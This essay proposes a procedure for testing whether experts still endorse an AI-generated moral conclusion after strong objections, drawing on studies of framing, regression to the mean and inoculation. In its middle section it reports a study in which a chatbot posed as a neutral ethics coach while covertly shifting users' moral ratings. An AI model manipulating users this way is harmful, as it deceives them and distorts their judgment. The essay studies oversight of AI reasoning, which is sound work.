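# Testing endorsed moral conclusions against the strongest objections

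## Why endorsers are asked a second time

Testing an endorsed moral conclusion is a proposed way to decide how far to trust a moral claim that an AI system came up with by itself. Experts in ethics read the system's argument, and some of them accept its conclusion. The organisers then show these endorsers the strongest objections anyone can find, including some written by a second AI model, and ask whether they still accept the conclusion. The proposal is part of a wider discussion in AI safety and philosophy about whether people can check the work of systems that may come to reason better than they do.

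### The missing answer key

Most tests of an AI system have answers that someone can check. An examiner can run the code a model wrote, and a proof-checking program can verify a formal proof line by line. Ethics has no such check. A model learns its ethics largely from human moral writing, so when it repeats a position from that writing, a reader can look up who has defended it and how critics replied. When the model offers a conclusion that nobody has held, the reader finds nothing. The model may have followed familiar premises further than any human author had, or it may have made a mistake and reached a view that nobody holds because it is wrong.

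An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model argues as follows, and suppose that nobody has drawn the conclusion before:

1. Imposing a serious risk on someone without their consent wrongs that person.
2. Wronging someone creates a duty of repair.
3. So whoever imposes such a risk owes compensation, even if no harm follows.

A man fires a rifle across a public footpath and hits nobody, and the walkers go home without knowing. Most people would probably agree that he did something badly wrong. Few would think he owes each walker money, though the model implies that he does. Knowing what courts would award the walkers, or what the public thinks, would not settle whether (3) is true.

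Some researchers work around the missing answer key by grading the reasoning instead of the verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases, experts wrote 23,018 grading criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how they bear on each other, and a second expert reviewed each set. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar also avoids assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. These grades are useful for comparing models, but they aren't enough to decide whether to believe (3). Somebody may need to decide that, because AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

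### Why ask experts

Moral conclusions have no answer key, but asking whether experts accept a conclusion after reading the argument and thinking it over is a more promising test than checking whether it agrees with existing opinion, which would reject every new conclusion, good or bad. An essay from the research organisation Forethought points out that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. On those views, acceptance on reflection comes close to being what the test is meant to detect. On other views, it is only evidence that the conclusion is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the experts can tell strong arguments from weak ones.

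A related proposal relies on the same ability. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog grants that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and suggests an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade AI systems on philosophical competence, developers would use the grades to make better systems, and those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would judge how well a system reasons and ignore, as far as possible, whether they agree with it. The proposal assumes that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. For example, many readers can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, did excellent work, though they could never have written it.

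### Whether the premise holds

There is some support for this, at least if recognising good work means having stable preferences about it. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports a study in which philosophers rated anonymised answers from human experts and an AI system once a year. Over time, their ratings of the AI answers rose above those of the human answers, while the philosophers grew more critical of AI's capacity for genuine thought. The same pattern appears in law, where the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen US law professors, marking blind, rated AI answers to contract law questions above their colleagues' answers.

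These ratings can't show that the preferred answers were right, since nobody had an independent way to check. The evidence from mathematics, where proofs can be checked, is less reassuring. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) collected the reflections of graders who had marked AI-written proofs mixed in with students' work. All but one said they couldn't tell which were which. They named misleading claims as a major difficulty, because to fail a wrong proof that looked logical they had to disprove it, which took far more time and effort than confirming a correct one. So good work may be easier to recognise than bad work that resembles it. A moral argument can go wrong in many more places than a proof, and there are no agreed rules of inference for catching the error.

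*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) also provides evidence on how completely philosophers can say what good moral reasoning should contain. Zhu and Lazar had models write grading criteria for cases, as philosophers had done for MoReBench. On 100 cases, criteria from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the content of the philosophers' criteria. Across eleven models and 100 cases that they had picked to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher had. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement that rubrics be general.

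The count should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique to one side, and its own criteria came out best, at more than four to one. The count also doesn't measure how good the reasoning is, since, as Zhu and Lazar say, moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. Even so, the result suggests that a competent philosopher working alone on a case leaves out things that matter. This is compatible with the premise, because writing criteria is a kind of production, and a philosopher who failed to think of a consideration might still see its force immediately once somebody pointed it out. That would be a good reason to give experts the objections instead of hoping that they come up with them.

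A deeper problem is that the premise is about good philosophy, which can reach a false conclusion. People who think Parfit brilliant reject many of his views. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, in which case ever more skilful graders would never converge on the truth. He thinks this far from obvious, since people seem to know some substantive things in philosophy. He also concedes that at some level the ability to recognise good work may stop exceeding the ability to do it, and puts the chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at around 60%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubts that chains of AI systems grading each other work as well as they would need to. An expert might therefore be right to judge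 the risk argument clever, clear and well organised even if (3) is false. The test has to measure whether people accept the conclusion, and it has to address how easily they accept it.

### Why a first yes is weak evidence

An expert who has just read the model's argument has heard from only one advocate. Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems call this arrangement consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a version in which a consultant argues for whichever of two opposing statements the experimenters assign. After three rounds, a judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The consultant argues for the assigned statement even when it is wrong, so convincing the judge is poor evidence that the statement is right. Human judges in the study corrected their judgments through debate, in which each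 side has an advocate. An expert reading the risk argument is in the position of a consultancy judge, because the model picked the premises and their order and may well have left out objections such as the driver who would owe money to half the town.

People also change their moral judgments for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice shifted their judgments whether or not it came with a supporting argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach for five minutes while nudging the user's rating of an immoral act on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot pushed ratings up if they started below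 5 and down if they started above 5, regardless of which rating was correct, and the changes lasted. Moral philosophers are probably harder to move than these participants, but how much harder is unclear.

Reading also demands less than writing. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes "nodding along" with a text from producing one, because a reader easily lets an approximate word pass where a writer would have had to choose. His worry is about authors who approve AI-written prose as their own, but it also applies to an expert who approves a model's premise 2 without having to decide what "repair" means. Fluent arguments have also become easy to produce. Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026) quotes Lazar on AI systems that can "one-shot a superficially-plausible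 philosophy paper". If a model can write a persuasive case for nearly anything, experts will endorse some unsound conclusions along with the sound ones, and endorsement alone will do little to separate them.

### The procedure

The stricter test gives the other side a hearing before anyone counts the answers. It has five steps.

1. Present. Experts read the model's argument for the new conclusion.
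2. Record. Each expert says whether they accept the conclusion, and the organisers write the answer down before the expert sees any of the objections to come.
3. Collect objections. The organisers gather the best objections they can get, from human critics and from a second model that had no part in producing the argument.
4. Confront. Each endorser reads the objections.
5. Ask again. Each endorser says whether they still accept the conclusion.

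In the first round, researchers present a moral conclusion and record who endorses it. In the second, they confront the endorsers with the strongest objections and ask again. The result is a survival if the endorser still accepts the conclusion and a reversal if not. Neither result shows by itself whether the conclusion is true. One reason is that weak, already answered objections in the first round can inoculate endorsers against stronger ones. Another is that people often keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

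### Two kinds of objection

Philosophers who study knowledge distinguish two kinds of objection. A rebutting objection gives a reason to think the conclusion false. A critic of the risk argument can point to driving. Every driver exposes thousands of strangers to some chance of injury without their agreement. If (3) were true, every driver would owe money to thousands of people who came to no harm. Hardly anyone can believe that, so (3) looks false. An endorser persuaded by this objection knows only that there is a mistake somewhere in premises 1 and 2 or in the step from them to (3). The model's defender can reply that premise 1 concerns serious risks, and a trip to the shops puts only a tiny risk on each passer-by. The critic can then bring up the drunk driver, who does impose serious risks and would apparently have to find and pay everyone he swerved past.

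An undercutting objection shows that the argument fails to support its conclusion, without showing the conclusion false. A critic might say that compensation gives people back what they lost, or its value in money, and the walkers on the footpath lost nothing. The man with the rifle may instead owe them an apology and a serious effort never to do it again. Premise 2 sounds right as long as "repair" can mean an apology, but (3) follows only if it means payment, so the argument depends on confusing the two. Still, (3) might be true for some other reason. Perhaps living under a serious risk is itself a loss, or making people pay for the risks they impose is the fairest way to discourage such risks.

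An undercutting objection may barely weaken a familiar moral view, because other arguments support it. A conclusion that nobody held before usually has only the model's argument to support it. An endorser who grants the point about apology, and has nothing to put in its place, is back where they were before they read the argument. They now have a reason to stop accepting (3). Unlike the point about apology, the driving objection, if it works, also gives them a reason to think that the rifleman owes nothing.

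### What has been tried

Nobody seems to have published a trial of all five steps, though philosophers are busy with AI-written arguments. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, describes journals flooded with AI-generated submissions and several efforts to measure how well AI systems do philosophy. In July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written by Anthropic's model Claude. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, calls it wholly AI-written, but in the account its human author, Simon Goldstein, gives in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The conclusion was therefore his, and in any case editors and referees often publish papers whose conclusions they reject.

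The *AI Philosophy Competition*, funded by Forethought, comes closer to the ladder's first rung. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will judge essays written mostly by AI systems. Entries are due by 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. The judges will pick the best essays, but they don't have to say whether they believe a winning essay's conclusion or would still believe it after a good reply.

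The experiment closest to the second round is *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which used lay participants. They judged on a six-point scale whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five. The experimenter reminded them of their answer, had them read aloud a counterargument that ChatGPT had written in advance, and asked the question again. The researchers had prepared two counterarguments for each dilemma so that they could challenge participants whichever way they had answered. The second round can use the same procedure of recording an answer, challenging it and asking again. But the participants were defending their own reaction to a familiar dilemma, and no model had argued them into it beforehand. Nobody has yet measured how an expert who came to accept (3) because a model made a good case for it responds to the point about apology.

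## Recording the first endorsement

To find out whether the point about apology changes an endorser's mind, the organisers need to know what the endorser thought, and why, before reading it. Two experts can both accept that the rifleman owes the walkers money, but for such different reasons that the same objection should change only one expert's mind. People also change their answers to moral questions without being shown anything new. Unless the organisers know how often this happens, they will wrongly attribute some of these changes to the objections.

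### What to write down

Before any objection appears, each expert answers six questions. The answers below belong to an invented endorser of the risk argument.

| Question | One endorser's answer |
|---|---|
| Do you accept the conclusion? | Yes (6 out of 7) |
| How likely is each premise to be true, and how likely is it that the conclusion follows? | Premise 1, 90%; premise 2, 80%; the step to (3), 95% |
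| How confident are you that the conclusion is true? | 90% |
| Why do you accept it? | "He gambled with the walkers' lives for fun. He shouldn't get that for free." |
| Which objections have you already thought of? | "Driving, but the risk to any one person is tiny." |
| What would change your mind? | "A serious risk where paying unharmed people is plainly absurd." |

The rating out of 7 records changes too small to turn a yes into a no. The yes should come before the list of objections, because listing them may well lower an expert's rating of the conclusion. The list helps in interpreting later results. This endorser already has a reply to the driving case, so it would not be impressive if their acceptance survived it. Critics can use the last answer to choose an objection. This endorser's answer points to the drunk driver case, and if they still accept (3) after considering it, the organisers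 can ask why.

Asking endorsers for reasons in their own words helps guard against their approving a conclusion because it is well written. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest GPT model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred Americans rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. The news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, adds that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead.

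Those raters were lay people and the model is now old, but expert judges have since reached similar verdicts in the philosophers' yearly ratings and the law professors' blind marking. A high rating doesn't show how much of the approval was for the wording. An endorser who has to explain (3) without the model's phrases will sometimes notice that they can't, or will write "he should make it up to them", which shows the organisers that the endorser had an apology in mind all along.

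### The conclusion and the argument

The percentages in the table fit together only if the endorser has reasons for (3) that the model never gave. If premise 1, premise 2 and the step are independent of each other, the chance that all three hold is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%, yet the endorser is 90% confident in (3). The other 22 points have to come from the 32% chance that the argument fails, so the endorser must think (3) would still have about a two-thirds chance of being true if it did. This fits their stated reason, "He shouldn't get that for free", which is about fairness or deterrence, while the model's argument is about repair.

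If the endorser reads the point about apology and agrees that it destroys the step to (3), their confidence should fall from 90% to about 68%, and they can honestly go on accepting the conclusion. A second endorser, who gave the same figures for the premises and the step but was only 70% confident in (3), was relying almost entirely on the model's argument. The same objection should lower that endorser's confidence to about 5%. An organiser who had recorded only two yeses would see one endorsement survive and the other reversed, and might think the first endorser was stubborn. The arithmetic treats all the ways the argument could fail alike, and few philosophers hold such exact probabilities, but rough figures are enough to distinguish these two endorsers.

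An expert can also admire an argument and reject its conclusion, as many of Parfit's readers do. *MoReBench* tested its grading criteria by having six experts write reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion in each of 30 cases, while five others wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. When a model scored both against the criteria, the two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. Good reasoning was available on both sides of the same cases, so an expert's praise for an argument doesn't show that the expert endorses its conclusion.

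The organisers should ask the same question in the same way in both rounds. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on how they were asked. If the first round asks for a rating of (3) alone and the second asks endorsers to choose between (3) and a rival view, a changed answer may be due to the new question rather than the objection.

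### Private or public answers

Experts could answer publicly under their own names or privately to the organisers. Philosophers who expect colleagues to read their reasons will probably take more care over them, and public answers let outsiders see who accepted what and decide how much to trust those experts' judgment.

But someone who has told the profession that the rifleman owes money has a reputation to protect when the objections arrive. Psychologists have found that people see leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical and ineffective, and a philosopher may fear being seen the same way. Some conclusions would then survive because their endorsers were embarrassed to retract them. Publicity could also change who endorses. A new conclusion will often sound odd, and a cautious expert may publicly reject one they privately find convincing. The remaining endorsers would include more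 than their share of people who enjoy defending odd views, and those people would be hard to dissuade whatever the merits of (3).

Private answers therefore suit the test better. The organisers can give each expert a code number that links the first answers to the second, and publish the list of panel members and the reasons without showing who wrote which. This loses some accountability, and it doesn't remove commitment, since a person who has typed out why the rifleman should pay may feel bound by it even if only the organisers read it. The organisers have to accept this, because without a record they would have nothing to compare the second answer with.

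### Change without any objection

Spontaneous change is the share of people who change their answer between two askings without being shown anything in between. For familiar moral dilemmas it is surprisingly large. Researchers asked 288 people from an online panel, most of them British, to read six stories in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and to rate from 1 to 7 whether the sacrifice should be made. Six to eight days later the same people rated the same stories, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. About half the ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but in about one case in five people left their original side of the scale: 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, moving by three and a half points on average,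 and another 6% moved onto it.

Some of these people might have changed their answers for good reasons after thinking the stories over. To look for signs of this, the researchers asked again after another week, when 241 people took part. Someone who changes their mind for a reason ought to keep the new view, but people who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again. About 16% said that thinking or talking about the stories had changed their mind on at least one of them, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings.

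The risk conclusion is a general claim, and people may not hold general claims any more steadily than reactions to stories. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas with agreement with the general statements in two standard questionnaires about morality. The two were about equally stable on three measures, and again reasons couldn't easily explain the changes.

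Some of this movement is improvement rather than noise. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people who judged pairs of morally equivalent cases became less inconsistent when they got a chance to answer again. An endorser might at first demand payment from the rifleman and let off the drunk driver, then bring the two verdicts into line simply because somebody asked again. The organisers have to count this too as a change that no objection caused, even if it is an improvement.

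It's hard to say whether an expert who has worked through a whole argument would give steadier answers than people paid a dollar a session. The expert has thought harder and will probably remember their answer, and merely repeating it would make them look more stable than they are. But an expert who first saw the conclusion last week has no settled opinion about it. The organisers can measure spontaneous change by asking endorsers twice, a week apart, before any of them sees an objection. They can also show no objections to some endorsers, who would serve as a control group.

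### Whether expertise steadies judgment

Many philosophers have argued that their training protects them from the influences that sway lay people. Experimenters have tested this "expertise defence" mostly by changing the order or wording of moral cases. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, killing one person to save five. In Push, someone shoves a man in front of the boxcar, also killing one to save five. People who see Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who see Switch first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, across three types of case.

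The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is more worrying for a test of moral conclusions. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, and it would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases so that both would sway philosophers the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it, they were 62% and 29%, though these people had surely heard of the doctrine already. Schwitzgebel suspects that the order influenced their verdicts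 on the cases, and that they then picked principles to justify those verdicts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether experts who think carefully are less swayed by the order in which cases are presented. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the others. Among all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally bad (or equally good) when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. The effect was no smaller in philosophers, in people told to reflect, or in philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors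 specialising in ethics, the order changed the share from 26% to 56%, counting Push together with a variant in which the victim falls through a trapdoor.

Wording mattered even more. The same study included a well-known puzzle about a disease that will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

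One result from 2012 didn't hold up in the larger study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no real difference. Only 66 philosophers took the questionnaire in a form close to the original, too few to settle the matter. Philosophers' judgments may be more stable about principles than about cases, which would help a test that asks about a principle like (3). But philosophers had argued for decades over the principle in that study.

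Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more support for the defenders. They tested moral philosophers and lay people on five kinds of misleading presentation. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Lay people agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, while philosophers showed no significant difference. However, the presentation of the disease puzzle still affected the philosophers' answers, and their advantage over all five scenarios was too small to be statistically significant. In the discussion under the post, Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would also lose significance after a correction for testing several effects at once, though he would bet that it holds up.

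Philosophers also dispute what the experiments measure. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) argues against Ryberg that philosophers get enough feedback to make their intuitions trustworthy. Another reply is that one case can teach you something about the next, so a shift in judgment may be learning. That seems unlikely for professors who have taught the trolley problem for years. A better defence is that philosophers with a long-held view of Push remember their answer instead of working out a new one each time, so the order of the cases shouldn't matter. This may be true of the few who have published on the subject, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves say they are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from order effects. But this defence doesn't apply to a new conclusion, because no expert has an old answer to remember.

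The organisers can at least find out how much the layout of the model's argument matters. Half the experts could read about the rifleman before premise 1 and half after (3). If far more experts in one half endorse (3), some of those endorsements depend on where the story appeared, but comparing the two groups won't show which ones. This is why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't accurately estimate such effects without also testing the same people under both versions.

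### Regression to the mean

Even if no one became less sympathetic to (3), the endorsers' average would probably fall at the second asking through regression to the mean, because the organisers picked them for their high scores. An expert's 6 reflects partly their lasting opinion and partly chance factors, such as their mood that day or a generous reading of "repair". Experts whose scores were raised by chance are more likely to be picked, but the next time, chance is as likely to lower their scores as to raise them.

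Suppose the whole panel averages 3.5 on the 7-point scale, the endorsers average 6.0, and the test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between two askings with nothing in between, is 0.7. If the panel's average and spread stay the same, the expected second score is

panel mean + reliability × (endorsers' mean − panel mean) = 3.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 5.25.

The endorsers' average has dropped by three-quarters of a point, to 5.25, before anyone has shown them an objection. If they still average 5.25 after reading the objections, the objections had no effect on average. If they average 4.5, the objections account for only half of the total fall. The score expected without objections depends on the reliability of the measure. It is 5.15 at a reliability of 0.66, the figure from the online panel, and 5.75 at 0.9.

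A fall in the average also means that some experts will stop endorsing the conclusion. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, an expert who gave a 6 has about a one-in-eight chance of giving a rating below the midpoint next time. Ratings from the experts who rejected (3) should rise. If they averaged 2.0 at first, they should average about 2.45 the next time, even if the experts hear nothing new in its favour. The organisers therefore need first ratings from everyone on the panel, including those who won't take part in the second round, to work out the panel's average and how far the endorsers stood above it.

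Asking people to rate the conclusion twice before they see any objection mostly solves the problem. The organisers use the first rating to choose the endorsers and the second as the starting point. The second rating already includes nearly all of the fall caused by selection, so a further fall after the objections is harder to attribute to selection.

### Finding enough experts

*MoReBench* offers a precedent for recruiting. Its team hired 53 experts in moral philosophy. Of these, 64% had doctorates, and the rest had lower degrees and relevant professional experience. They came from ten countries, though more than half were from the United States, and about a quarter were women. The team paid them well above the local minimum wage but did not ask them to accept a new moral conclusion. For the risk argument, the organisers would also want people who work on the ethics of risk or on compensation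 law, who are most likely to notice that "repair" has two meanings.

Fifty-three people may be too few. If 40% of them endorsed (3), the second round would begin with 21 endorsers. If a fifth of those changed their answers spontaneously, the organisers should expect about four reversals without any objections, and chance could easily put the number anywhere from one to eight. An effect of three or four minds changed by the objections would be hard to detect. With a panel of 497, the size of the philosophers' group in the 2015 study, there would be about 200 endorsers and 30 to 50 spontaneous changes, so an effect of the same proportion would be easy to detect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited that many by emailing university departments, but their short questionnaire took only a minute or two per case. It would be much harder to find 497 philosophers willing to read a new argument closely,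 write down their reasons, and do it again a week later.

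## How rebutted objections in the first round make endorsers harder to move

Philosophers expect an argument to deal with objections. A good philosopher arguing that the rifleman owes the walkers money would raise the driving objection and reply that premise 1 concerns only serious risks. If the model left this out, many experts would rightly think less of its argument. But since 1961 psychologists have found that people who read a weak objection to something they believe, together with a reply, are better at resisting strong objections later, an effect they call inoculation. An endorser who has already read a reply to the driving objection may be harder to move in the second round for that reason alone, and the organisers could mistake this for a sign that (3) is sound.

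Some of the resistance is reasonable. If the model's reply about driving is good, an endorser who has read it shouldn't change their mind when a critic brings up driving again. But that reply gives no reason to doubt that the rifleman might owe an apology instead of money. If endorsers take the apology point less seriously because the model has already answered a different objection, then the survival of (3) depends partly on the model's skill in picking which objections to answer.

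### How inoculation works

The name comes from a comparison with vaccines. A weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies, which later protect it against the full-strength virus. The psychologist William McGuire thought beliefs could work the same way. He started with cultural truisms, his term for beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected people to be confident about truisms but bad at defending them, because they had never needed to. On his account, inoculation has three steps.

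1. Threat. The person realises that someone could attack the belief. A warning can bring this about, and so can an unexpected counterargument.
2. Refuted counterargument. The person reads an objection in a weak form, along with a reply to it.
3. Practice. The threat motivates the person to look for reasons of their own, and they get used to defending the belief.

In the risk argument, the mention of driving would be the threat, and the reply about serious risks would refute it. The practice is whatever endorsers do afterwards, such as working out where a serious risk begins or thinking of other cases that support (3). A text with only supporting arguments contains no threat. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, explains that such a text dwells on the obvious and gives readers no motive to use what they read.

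The test procedure may itself inoculate endorsers, whatever the text contains. Telling experts at the start that objections will follow, as an ethics board might require, warns them, and asking "Which objections have you already thought of?" then gives them some practice. How much this matters is unclear. Philosophers would surely produce more arguments than the students in McGuire's first experiment, which he ran with Papageorgis. About half of the students who had to write their own defence of a truism without an outline produced one argument or none, according to Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*.

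Listing objections could also have the opposite effect. Foster ran a pilot study in which undergraduates spent five minutes writing arguments against widely held beliefs. Their opinions tended to move towards the arguments they had written, and more of them had changed their minds a week later. The pilot had no control group, so some of them may have changed their minds anyway. The organisers will ask all the experts the same questions, so this shouldn't bias a comparison between experts who read different versions of the model's text.

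### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis asked students to rate truisms about health on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers meant more agreement. In the averages Vinson gives, students who read nothing relevant scored 12.62, and those who read only a strong attack scored 6.64, roughly the border between "probably false" and "uncertain". Students who read supporting arguments two days before the attack scored 7.39, only slightly higher. Those who had instead read objections with replies scored about 10 after the attack, so they still thought the truism probably true.

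The 1961 report gave less statistical detail than readers would now expect, so it was unclear how large the effect had been. In 2023 Fransen, Mollen and colleagues published a preregistered replication, *Sixty Years Later*. They used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is of great importance. They randomly assigned students at three Dutch universities to read essays that raised and refuted objections to these beliefs, essays that only supported the beliefs, or nothing. The students then rated the beliefs. Two to seven days later they all read a strong attack on each belief and rated the beliefs again. These are the average ratings across the two beliefs for the final sample of 679 students.

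| What students read first | Before the attack | After the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with replies | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The refuted objections prevented a little over a third of the fall seen in students with no preparation. Fransen and colleagues report the difference as an effect size, *f*, which for two groups of equal size is half the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. For refuted objections, *f* was 0.21 compared with no preparation and 0.26 compared with supporting arguments. The team's conservative estimates for the original experiment were 0.43 and 0.34, so the effect compared with no preparation seems to have been about half as large the second time.

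The supporting essays produced the highest ratings before the attack and the largest fall after it. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect, and it would mislead anyone who relied on the first round alone. If a model gives only the case for (3), people may endorse (3) more enthusiastically but give it up more easily.

The size of the fall also depends on where people started. Students who had read refuted objections fell 1.00 point less than those who had read supporting arguments, but their second rating was only 0.54 points higher. The rest of the difference was already there before the attack, when readers of supporting arguments were a little above students who had read nothing and readers of refuted objections were a little below them. The moral test would also record the first answer just after the expert has read the text, so its organisers should compare final ratings as well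 as falls.

The replication was less successful for the belief about antibiotics than for the one about education. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points among students who had read refuted objections and by 3.04 among those who had read nothing. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, which are not significantly different. Fransen and colleagues suggest that their antibiotics texts, over sixty years old, may have lost credibility. Another likely reason is that the attack on antibiotics did little damage even without inoculation, so there was less to prevent.

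A meta-analysis of 54 tests of the theory, published before the replication, also found that refuted objections protected beliefs better than supporting arguments (an average *f* of about 0.11) or nothing (about 0.21). Suppose half the endorsers who read a text without objections reverse in the second round. With an effect of 0.21, about 34% would reverse after a text with refuted objections, if opinions follow a bell curve and philosophers respond as the people in these studies did. Among 21 endorsers, three or four more would keep (3) because of how the model wrote its case.

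None of these experiments tested whether the belief was worth protecting. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should get a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early, which doctors no longer recommend. The psychologists counted resistance as a success because they had written the attacks as propaganda, and they told the students so afterwards. The organisers of the moral test don't know whether (3) is true, so they can't count resistance as a success.

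### Who is left to ask

A text with objections could raise the survival rate through inoculation, but it may also do so by discouraging experts who would have reversed later from endorsing the conclusion in the first round. The moral test sends only endorsers to the second round, so these experts would never reach it. Fransen and colleagues selected participants in a similar way. They excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the reading, because they wanted to study people who firmly held both.

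Suppose 100 experts read a version of the argument without objections. Fifty endorse (3), and 25 of those still accept it after the second round. Another 100 read a version that raises and answers the driving case. The case leads ten waverers, who would otherwise have endorsed (3) and dropped it in the second round, to reject it at once. So only 40 endorse (3), and 25 of them still accept it at the end. The survival rate rises from 50% to about 62%, though the same number of people end up convinced and nobody has become more stubborn.

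The organisers can guard against this by also reporting what percentage of all the experts who read each version accept (3) at the end. Here it is 25% for both. If the version with objections makes people resistant, this figure will be higher for that version too, unless it also put off experts who would otherwise have stayed convinced.

### Objections that the first text left out

The organisers most need to know whether a reply to one objection protects people against a different one. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an experiment in which 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois read short messages about health truisms in a single two-hour session. McGuire told them that it was a test of analytic thinking and had them underline the key clause in each paragraph. Some messages attacked a truism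 with objections that an earlier or later message refuted, and others attacked it with different objections. For example, one pair of objections to the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year was that the visits would swamp medical facilities and hinder specialisation. The other pair was that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor about symptoms until the next check-up.

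Students who read no attack and no defence averaged 12.4 on the 15-point scale. The averages after an attack were as follows.

| What students read besides the attack | Attack used refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 9.9 |
| Supporting arguments only | | 10.5 |
| Refuted objections only | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Both | 11.9 | 11.5 |

Reading refuted objections alone protected the students almost completely against attacks that repeated those objections, and not at all against attacks that used new ones. Students who also read supporting arguments resisted new objections nearly as well as old ones. The bottom row is the best guide to the model's text, because that text both argues for (3) and answers objections to it. On that evidence, a reply about driving would help endorsers withstand the point about apology, which is a problem for the test. Without the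 supporting arguments, the reply would leave them fully open to that point.

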